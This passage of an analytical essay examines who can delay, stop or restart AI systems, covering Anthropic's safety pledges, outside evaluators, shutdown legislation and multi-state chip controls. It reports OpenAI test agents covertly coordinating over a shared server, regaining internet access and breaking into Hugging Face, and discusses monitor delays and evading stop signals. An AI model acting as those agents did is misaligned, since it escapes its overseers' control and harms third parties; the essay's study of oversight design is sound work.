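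The promise to match careful competitors gives each of them something like a veto over delay. Suppose there are four, and each has a 70% chance of convincing Anthropic that its safety case is strong. If these chances are independent, all four succeed only 24% of the time. The other 76% of the time, at least one fails, and this promise doesn't require any delay. The promise that applies when Anthropic has a lead also lapses once a competitor catches up. Under both promises, Anthropic needs evidence before it has to wait, so it can go ahead when it is uncertain.

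These promises still have some value. They are easier to keep than a promise to stop alone, so outsiders have more reason to believe them. They also give competitors a reason to demonstrate good safeguards, because that could oblige Anthropic to match them. Anthropic also promised to state publicly, in its Risk Reports, when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky.

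### The critics' reply

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Calvin's complaints, which also include deals for $500 billion of computing power and Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research. On this view, Anthropic cannot treat the race as an outside force that prevents it from stopping, because it helps drive the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the industry police itself.

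Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions, including delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting export controls. The blogger thezvi accepted that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal, but thought other considerations had compelled several of them. The list is fair evidence that the company will give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence that it would let a competitor overtake it, which a pause might require.

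The critics could also draw the opposite conclusion from the credibility argument. If outsiders do not believe a promise, the company can make it harder to break instead of dropping it. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and required the trustees' consent to weaken it. If a company amends a promise before the promise becomes expensive to keep, people also have a reason to discount its next one. The board can change the 2026 commitments by the same procedure it used to change the old pledge.

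But making the pledge harder to break would be a mistake if Anthropic is right that a lone pause could make the world less safe. The trustees might then be unable to agree to release the company from a harmful promise, much as the House of Lords could protect a ruinous land tax in the earlier example. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was its eighth revision in less than three years and its fifth in 2026. A veto over every change would have let the trustees block corrections too.

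A narrower veto could cover only changes that weaken the policy, though somebody would have to decide which changes those are. The 2024 switch from testing every three months to every six would be hard to classify, since Anthropic would test less often but might test better. Dropping the pause pledge would clearly have counted as weakening the policy, so a narrow veto could have covered the most important change even if its holder and management disagreed about the smaller ones.

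Anthropic later softened the change a little by writing in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even in cases its specific commitments do not cover. This states an intention but leaves the decision with management, so the company could consider a pause, go ahead anyway, and still have kept its word.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed a different kind of check in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on each leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and the processes that train them are aligned, meaning that the models behave as intended. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same,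 according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Those supervisors work for an authority that can give a bank orders, but the evaluators would have no power to hold back a model. Their influence would come from what they could tell the public. According to *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Amodei wanted them to be able to publish their main findings without editorial control by the company.

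Agreeing on this took some negotiation. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Publication is an action, so a company's power to veto it weakens the company's promise of openness. For example, if an evaluator would publish an embarrassing finding 90% of the time and the company would independently agree 30% of the time, the public would learn of it only 27% of the time.

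On 15 October Anthropic announced terms that gave up most of this control. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They did not receive access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what the company removed.

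METR was the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic planned two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier could publish without approval, but those in the lowest would need Anthropic's consent to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the lowest tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

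METR can publish its findings but cannot block decisions, so it cannot keep a dangerous model running by refusing to consent to a shutdown, as the holder of a second veto could. Publication could also make the company's other promises more believable. Outsiders do not know whether the Trust would ever refuse a Risk Report, or whether management describes its safeguards accurately. Evaluators who work alongside the company's risk team are better placed to find out. Cox's account of England after 1688 suggests that such scrutiny could matter even without a veto.

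Reuters reported experts' concern that the companies choose their own evaluators. A company that dislikes a report could pick a different evaluator next time, and an evaluator who wants to keep its access may soften its findings. A report published after a release may also come too late to prevent harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December, the blogger thezvi welcomed the evaluators but concluded that the companies had not given them the full access promised, because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property.

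Anthropic had therefore largely put the first part of Amodei's plan into practice by December. In November, Amodei (2026) confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that work with the evaluators had begun. OpenAI's progress is less clear. It had pledged to match the commitment and had negotiated with reviewers, but does not seem to have announced a team with comparable terms.

### The White House accord

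On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

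The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, in which the companies agreed that the committee would "ensure any issues identified are remediated". A committee could hardly ensure this if management could ignore it, so a company might reasonably let it delay a release. But the accord does not mention such a power, or require a company to fix the issues before it deploys a model. OpenAI's safety committee already had a stronger formal right than the accord describes.

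| Outsider or committee | Power to block or delay a release | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None announced | Yes, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | None announced | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Outside auditor under the accord | None stated | None stated; reports to the board committee |
| Board committee under the accord | None stated, but must see that problems are fixed | None stated |

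The auditor under the accord is therefore an adviser to the board. METR has more freedom than the accord requires, because it can take its findings to the public. The accord also leaves the choice of auditor to each company and sets no common method of testing. A company could comply by hiring either a demanding evaluator or a lenient one. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could narrow the difference between evaluators.

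The accord is voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". There is little public evidence of what the six companies had done by December to carry it out. Some companies already had parts of it in place, such as OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's evaluators, so it will be hard to tell how much the accord changed.

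The signatories conceded that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei had already gone further in an earlier essay, calling for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks, much as American regulators can ground unsafe aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself. An agency that could block models would hold a veto that Anthropic's board could not remove by amending the company's policy.

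## Who can shut down a running AI system

The agency that Amodei proposed could block the release of a dangerous model. A commitment to stop a model that is already running is a commitment to act, and the hypothesis predicts that each extra party that must consent makes a stop less likely. Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they design reactor shutdown systems.

A reactor protection system has several separate sets of instruments, called channels, that detect signs of danger such as high pressure. Each channel votes to shut the reactor down or leave it running, and the designers choose how many votes a shutdown requires. Suppose each channel, independently of the others, misses 1% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks when nothing is wrong. The last two columns of the table show what would happen over a million checks if 1,000 of them took place during a real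 danger.

| Votes needed for a shutdown | Dangers missed | False alarms | Missed, per million checks | Needless shutdowns, per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 20 | 100 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.1 | 19,900 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.3 | 300 |

Requiring two channels to agree gives each a veto over the shutdown. Compared with a single channel, this nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles missed dangers. Letting either channel act alone nearly eliminates missed dangers but almost doubles false alarms. Because safe moments are far more common than dangerous ones, the operators would then suffer nearly 20,000 needless shutdowns to catch about 20 more dangers, which would be the better choice if shutdowns were harmless. With three channels and a two-vote rule, both errors are rare because no single channel can block or cause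 a shutdown.

The designers also have to decide how to count a channel that sends no signal. Suppose engineers take one of the three out for repair. If the system counts it as a vote to keep running, the other two must both vote for a shutdown, and the system misses 1.99% of dangers. If the system counts it as a vote to shut down, either of the other two can trigger a shutdown alone, and the system misses 0.01%. Engineers commonly design a channel to vote for a shutdown when it loses power.

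Voting does not help with mistakes that all the channels share. If a shared design flaw made all three channels miss one danger in 200, the two-of-three system would miss about 0.5% of dangers instead of 0.03%. A fourth channel with the same flaw would miss those dangers too.

### When OpenAI decided to stop

OpenAI had at least two chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what staff knew and did each time.

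On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. They traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. They saw that agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the company did not need to stop the test, perhaps because ExploitGym asks models to hack and some hacking would have looked normal.

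The agents' heavy use of the server crashed it on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement server. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within about a day the agents had regained internet access, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman seeking answers from OpenAI, complained that the company had let evaluations continue after both alerts. This is slightly unfair to the July responders, because the evaluations did stop briefly. But the responders had fixed the faults they knew about without understanding that the agents were working together, so they restarted the evaluations with much of the danger still there.

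Nobody seems to have vetoed a shutdown in June. The report records only that the on-call staff advised against one, not who would have decided if they had advised the opposite. Their mistake resembles a reactor channel failing to detect a real danger. Giving a second team the power to stop the test on its own might have corrected the mistake, but requiring a second person's consent to stop the test could not have.

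In late May a second, internal team had noticed an agent using the improvised message board and had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July crash did not grasp how significant this was. Two-of-three voting would have failed here too, because it works only if every channel is watching for the same danger and its vote reaches the system that counts the votes.

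An order to stop a model is of little use if nobody knows where all the copies are running. After OpenAI decided to stop, it took more than a week to finish. An alert on 19 July led staff to connect the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and they began shutting down ExploitGym. By 23 July they believed they had shut down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one more copy from the family that staff had since found.

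Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Casar objected that outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which includes the June decision but not what the other team saw in May. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the company also did not give Congress a log of the attack. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent such an unflattering account.

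### Thirty minutes to establish a false alarm

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, explains that monitoring software now pages researchers and security engineers when it detects misaligned or dangerous actions. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI referred Casar to this post in its reply to him on 31 August.

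The new rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June. To let the test continue, the responders would have needed evidence that the alert was false, and the alert was correct: the agents were using the server in ways OpenAI had not intended. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, such as those for breaches of a critical security boundary. OpenAI was still working out how to rank alerts, so a mistaken ranking could let a dangerous test continue as easily as mistaken advice did in June.

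The rule also depends on somebody answering the page. OpenAI said in August that it was building a way to end an evaluation automatically if responders did not reply within a short time. Suppose responders answer 95% of pages in time, and pause a dangerous run 90% of the time when they answer. If the run continues when nobody answers, it stops 85.5% of the time. Ending it automatically when nobody answers raises that to 90.5%. The automatic stop treats a missing reply as a signal to stop, as a reactor protection system can do with a failed channel.

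OpenAI also has not explained how many people must agree that an alert is false. The technical report refers to safety, security and research teams. Suppose each of the three has a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing a real alert, independently of the others. A dangerous run would then continue 27% of the time if any one team could dismiss an alert, but only 0.1% of the time if all three had to agree. But if each team also had a 20% chance of failing to recognise a false alert within 30 minutes, the unanimous rule would pause 49% of the safe runs that set off an alert, and researchers would want a looser rule.

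Half an hour may also be too long. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a problem, so nearly an hour could pass before anyone has to pause a run. On 11 July, the agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials with one another only 26 minutes after they first extracted internal data from the company. OpenAI eventually wants to shut down severe cases without a human decision.

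Automatic shutdown removes the human veto but makes shutdown depend on the monitor. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour with hindsight, and a new kind would be a harder test. The finding also covers only missed dangers, not false alarms. If an automatic system often stopped safe work, staff would have a strong reason to weaken it or switch it off.

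### One secretary's order

OpenAI's rule applies only to OpenAI, which can change it. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would let the federal government order a shutdown and would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to stop all or part of a system. It covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

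The secretary of homeland security would give the order, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA). The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither could block the order. If each of the three would support a justified shutdown with probability 0.8 and an unjustified one with probability 0.05, and they decided independently, the possible rules would compare as follows:

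| Who must support the order (illustrative) | Justified shutdown ordered | Unjustified shutdown ordered |
|---|---|---|
| The secretary alone, as in the bill | 80% | 5% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% |
| Any one of the three | 99% | 14% |
| Any two of the three | 90% | 0.7% |

Giving the other two officials a veto would make the threat of a shutdown much weaker, as the hypothesis predicts. A two-of-three rule does better than the bill on both counts. But all three officials serve the same president, who can dismiss them, and they would probably read the same intelligence reports, so the extra votes would add less than these figures imply. Convening three officials would also take time. The case for giving the secretary sole authority is therefore stronger than the table suggests, though that authority would leave a company with little protection from a secretary who is careless or wants to punish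 it.

Under the bill, the company can object only after the secretary issues the order. It has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the petition is denied. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The secretary would not need the court's permission before ordering a shutdown, but the court could still undo it, because judges can generally suspend a government order while they consider a challenge.

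Another bill would give government silence the opposite effect. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, the National Security Agency would examine powerful models before release and recommend changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the company could deploy the model if the government missed the deadline. Suppose the agency would catch 90% of unsafe models but finishes only 70% of its reviews on time. Then 37% of unsafe models would be released, compared with 7% if a late review meant no release. The deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it also makes the safeguard depend on whether the agency has enough staff to finish its reviews on time.

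### Who carries out the order

The government could not itself switch off a model. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the bill gives the department no direct access to companies' servers. A company could therefore veto a shutdown in practice by refusing to carry it out, much as an American officer could have prevented a Thor launch by not turning his key. The bill relies on inspections and fines to deter refusal.

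After a hearing, the fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. A company that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in more than the fine each day, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it shut the system down. The department could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order. A court order is harder to treat as a business expense, but getting one could take too long in an emergency.

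The secretary would also depend on the company for information. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If it had taken the full 15 days to report this, the secretary would have heard from it on 4 August, three weeks after the break-in ended.

### What counts as an incident

The secretary could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, concealing its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The secretary could therefore sometimes act before anybody is hurt.

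Even so, a secretary with good evidence that an incident was about to happen could not yet give an order. Some supporters seem to have read the bill more broadly. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the head of one advocacy group praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risks in the part about the shutdown capabilities companies may have to build, not in the part about emergency orders.

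The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. His office's published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so its drafters could not have designed it around the incident. The government could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached Hugging Face, because the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and the main model was unreleased. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still listed whether the bill would cover a case like this as an open question.

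Some exclusion makes sense because companies test models by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and they would do less of this if success could bring a federal shutdown. If the exclusion ended when a system affected anything outside the test, companies would still have an incentive to test, and the shutdown power would still cover an attack on another company.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, after which he would have to introduce it again. His position will be stronger then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-ranking post and, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the November elections gave the party majorities in both chambers. But the Democrats' 56 senators fall short of the 60 votes most bills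 need in the Senate, and the president could veto the bill.

### Stopping a model through trade and market law

Even without a shutdown law, the American government had already caused one company to take its models offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and the government had learned of it. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

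Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. During that time, a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, became the best-scoring model that people could use. If the controls were meant to deny foreign users a powerful tool, they may instead have pushed some of them towards a Chinese one. The episode shows that a single department can quickly stop a leading product, and that a legal power meant for another purpose can stop far more than the order requires.

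Lieu's office called this an awkward use of export law and cited the case as another reason for the bill. But the bill's emergency power probably would not have applied. The case involved a method that lets people misuse a model, not a model sabotaging a shutdown, concealing its actions or pursuing its own goal, and nobody had reported deaths or damage on the scale the bill requires. The bill would let the secretary revise each year which companies and systems it covers, but not how it defines an incident.

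The European Commission has a power that fits the June case better. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model from the EU market. Article 93 of the AI Act allows such a measure where it is necessary and appropriate, without requiring a particular kind of incident. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, which could delay a measure but does not give the company a veto.

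Article 93 concerns the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from sale there and keep running it elsewhere. Even if the power had already applied in July, it would have been of little use against OpenAI's main model, because OpenAI had not put that model on any market.

### Who must agree to a restart

OpenAI's most damaging decision in July may have been to restart its evaluations. Keeping a system off until someone fixes it is a commitment to refrain, so giving a second person a veto over the restart should strengthen that commitment. A company could therefore let any responder stop a system but require two people to agree to restart it.

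Suppose the heads of security and research share control of a dangerous system. Each would stop it with probability 0.9, and each would agree to restart it too early with probability 0.3. All of these decisions are independent. The company keeps its promise only if somebody stops the system and it stays off until it is fixed.

| Rule for stopping | Rule for restarting | Promise kept |
|---|---|---|
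| One person decides | The same person decides | 63% |
| Both must agree | Both must agree | 74% |
| Either may act | Either may act | 49% |
| Either may act | Both must agree | 90% |

In this example, requiring both people to agree on both decisions still works better than having a single decision-maker, because premature restarts are the more common failure. The mixed rule works best because it uses the second veto only where it helps. Its benefit would shrink if both people relied on the same incomplete investigation, as OpenAI's responders might have done in July even if a second person had been required to sign off.

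OpenAI promised in its August post to set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and the technical report lists "approving restoration" among the decisions the company plans to assign. After the attack, the company did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations to run again. It has not publicly named anyone outside management who must consent to a restart, and it decided for itself when to resume training after later pauses.

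The AI Kill Switch Act has no procedure for restarting a system. The company must petition within 48 hours of the order, which may be enough time to show that the secretary made a mistake but probably not to repair a serious flaw. The secretary could presumably lift the order later, but the bill sets no standard for doing so and no deadline for answering a company that believes it has fixed the problem. The secretary could therefore veto a restart indefinitely, subject to the courts.

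Requiring both the secretary and an independent evaluator to approve a restart suits a dangerous system but not a false alarm. If each would promptly approve a safe restart 80% of the time, and their decisions were unrelated, both would do so only 64% of the time. Hospitals or utilities that relied on the system would bear part of the harm from the delay. Setting a deadline for a reasoned answer, and keeping the system off until the answer arrived, would reduce the delay without allowing a dangerous system to restart because a busy official hadn't replied.

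The restart in June required the Commerce Department to lift its controls and Anthropic then to decide to make the models available again. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with an added filter that blocked one technique for finding software flaws. The Kill Switch Act would let the secretary order a partial measure like this instead of a full shutdown. It would also direct the department to consider requiring that companies be able to disable single capabilities or switch to an earlier version. If Anthropic had already prepared the filter when the government raised the problem, it might not have needed to take the model offline for 18 days.

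## AI chips that need the consent of several states

The AI Kill Switch Act would give one government power over the companies within its reach. It would do little to reassure a rival government, because the officials in charge could decide never to order a shutdown. Two states that distrust each other might prefer a restriction that neither can lift alone. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building such a restriction into the chips that train and run AI models. Each chip would enforce rules that several states had signed, and no state could change the rules without the others' consent. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the study, which describes a possible system, not an existing one.

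### What the states would sign

The design puts an AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside one tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, so it can check a computation and block it. For example, a rule could block any training run above a certain amount of computing power unless the model has passed safety checks. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it.

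During assembly, the manufacturer would store the public keys of a few "approvers", probably major states or blocs, on the processor. The processor would use these keys to check digital signatures, and would install new rules only if every approver had signed them. Smaller states might act together as one approver.

Each version of the rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, as measured by the processor's own clock. If the owner had not installed a newer version by then, the chip would lock or fall back to a restrictive baseline. If the approvers could not agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, could extend the current one to prevent this.

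In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give a technical reason for making a chip's permission to run expire. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and can therefore block an order to stop, but blocking a renewal only ensures that the chip stops. The design therefore stops the chip unless it receives renewed consent.

### When one state refuses

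Suppose three approvers, like the three officials in the Kill Switch Act example, each sign independently with probability 0.8. A new rule then passes 51% of the time. The table shows how often the chips keep running under different rules for extending the current version, with four expiry dates a year.

| Signatures needed for an extension (illustrative) | Chips keep running at one expiry date | Chips keep running all year | Refusals that lock the chips |
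|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 7% | One |
| Any two | 90% | 64% | Two |
| Any one | 99% | 97% | Three |

When a state rejects a new rule, the other approvers may be able to keep the old one in force by extending it. If they can't, the refusal shuts down every chip under the agreement.

When new rules require unanimity, the starting rules can matter as much as the number of vetoes. Suppose the chips start with no limit on training, and the three states would accept limits no stricter than 10, 30 and 100 units of computing power respectively. The strictest limit they would all sign is 100, so the most risk-tolerant state sets the limit. But if the chips start with a limit of 10, and the states would accept loosening it to at most 10, 30 and 100, the most cautious state can keep it at 10. Aarne and Petrie describe a system of this second kind, in which a frightening incident leads states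 to ban all large computations and then allow exceptions over time.

If AI chips need every state's consent to keep running, a cautious state that cannot get a stricter limit can refuse to renew the looser one. Any other state can threaten to do the same for reasons unrelated to safety, and the state that would suffer least from a shutdown can hold out longest.

### Holding the chips hostage

Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could use this threat to extract excessive concessions. The danger would be greater if the approver had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign any renewal, which would stop everyone else's chips but not its own.

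Letting any one approver extend the current version would remove this threat but create a loophole. Suppose all three approvers agree on stricter rules after learning of a new danger. One of them could secretly sign an extension of the old version and keep using it in some of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed. If each approver independently had a 10% chance of doing this, there would be a 27% chance that at least one would. If an extension needed two signatures, two approvers would have to cheat, and the chance of that would be about 3%.

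With three approvers, however, a two-signature rule lets any two refuse an extension until the third meets their demands. Two-of-three voting works better in a reactor, where the channels do not bargain with each other.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies for secret extensions. The first is for chips to report which version they run, with a lock that prevents owners from reinstalling an old one. A state could still claim that some chips had gone missing in transit and run the old version on them in a secret data centre. The second is for each approver to keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and cannot produce two conflicting versions. They leave the details of the second remedy to further research.

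A baseline of uses that need no consent would reduce the damage if a state refused. In the version Petrie and colleagues describe, small clusters of chips could continue to run anything, and larger ones could continue to run models that the authorities had certified as safe. A state that withheld consent to extract concessions could then stop new research but not most existing services. However, nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a mistake in it would be hard to correct. A certified model might also turn out to be dangerous years later.

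### The case for keeping the veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting each state's power to stop the industry. AI development could affect everyone, and might even threaten humanity's survival, so perhaps it should continue only while all the major stakeholders consent. They think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only research chips, and chips serving existing users ran under a baseline that ruled out research.

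A state that had fallen behind in AI would gain the most from the veto, because it could threaten to stop the leader's chips unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto regularly, because the threat alone would give them leverage. But that leverage gives the leading state a reason to stay out of the agreement. The veto also rewards states for having little to lose, whether or not they care about safety.

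States could instead vote on new rules. If passing a rule took seven of ten votes, a state would need four votes to block one by itself. A state with fewer would have to worry that the others might, for example, slow down a type of chip it used more than they did. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto in practice, though a state unsure whether it would be in the minority might accept voting.

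A state could also bind only itself. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that an owner can commit to certain rules for a fixed period, with no way to revoke the commitment early. Two rivals could take turns committing a few more chips each, without either gaining a veto over the other's chips. Schelling's house buyer needed a third party who would refuse to release him from his bet, but here there would be no third party who could be bribed to release a state from its commitment. Because the commitments would expire, each side would have to renew early to reassure the other.

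### Whether a state would keep the agreement

A state might break the agreement outright, for example by training a forbidden model in secret. Aarne and Petrie model this with two rival blocs that each choose whether to comply or defect. If both comply, each receives a payoff of 1. If one defects, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out, and they race. If the race ends in catastrophe, both receive 0. Otherwise, the winner receives W and the loser receives 0.

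If d is the chance of catastrophe and p is the first defector's chance of winning without one, defecting is worth W × (1 − d) × p. A bloc does better by complying when this is less than 1. For example, Aarne and Petrie set W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, which makes the agreement stable as long as p is below 0.74. They based the 10% risk partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more, and they reasoned that the risk would be higher without coordination.

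The result depends heavily on how much a bloc wants to win. If W is 2, the limit on p falls to 0.56, so even a modest advantage from defecting first could break the agreement. The risk of catastrophe would have to rise to about one in three to bring the limit back to 0.75.

Aarne and Petrie write that complying is always better once d exceeds 1/W, but their model's condition gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. If W is 4 and d is 0.5, their threshold implies that the agreement is stable, yet a bloc with a 90% chance of winning would expect 4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.8 from defecting, well above 1. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 limit, which comes directly from the correct condition.

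Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. A bloc that is already ahead might not join. In the same example, an 80% chance of winning would make racing worth 1.08 to it, so its rival would have to offer concessions that made the agreement worth more. The model also allows only two choices, complying and defecting. It does not cover a state that obeys the rules but refuses to renew them, so it does not show whether the hostage problem would destroy the agreement.

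The study's comparison of two kinds of agreement is more useful for judging vetoes. In a verification agreement, states use the chips only to prove what they have done with them. If one state cheats, the others can immediately drop their own restraint. In a ruleset agreement, the chips enforce the limits, so if one state found a way around them, its rivals' chips would still be locked. The rivals would need new rules to catch up, and the cheating state could refuse to sign them. The veto makes a promise of restraint harder to break, but it would also make it harder for the other states to retaliate against a state that cheats.

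Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification agreement would probably be more stable if states could not defeat the verification, because a defector would have less time to build up a lead. The agreement's weakness is that all the states would still own unrestricted chips and could begin the forbidden work at once if it collapsed.

### Who could order a penalty

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes between the rules of an international agreement, the institution that penalises violations and the technology that detects or prevents them, and it covers only the technology. A signing rule for chips does not provide an institution to penalise violations. In a verification agreement, the penalty is whatever the other states decide to do, such as imposing sanctions, refusing to sell chips or abandoning their own limits. Any state can retaliate without another's consent, but nobody can order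 it to.

States could enforce a penalty through the chips if each chip needed a regularly renewed licence to operate. Suppose states A, B and C issue the licences, and C always approves licences for its own chips. A and B would each independently refuse C a licence with probability 0.8 if C had cheated and 0.05 if C had complied.

| Signatures a licence needs (illustrative) | C's chips stop after C cheats | C's chips stop although C has complied |
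|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0% | 0% |
| Any two | 64% | 0.25% |
| All three | 96% | 9.75% |

Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one major state as a protection against abuse, since disabling anyone's chips would then require a consensus. This could work against a smuggler whom no state wants to protect, but not against a state that can sign its own licences. Suppose three states, A, B and C, can sign licences. If a licence needs two signatures, A and B must both agree to punish C, much as NATO and the UN both had to agree to air strikes in Bosnia. If it needs all three, either A or B can punish C alone, but C can respond by refusing to license their chips.

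A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), instead gives the power to a central body, an Executive Council that could disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. Where existing methods gave too little assurance, owners would have to turn the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that it stayed off. The council would therefore not need proof of a violation to stop the chips. If it relied on sending a stop signal, however, an owner might block the signal, so the inspectors could matter more than the remote switch.

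### Sharing control over one system

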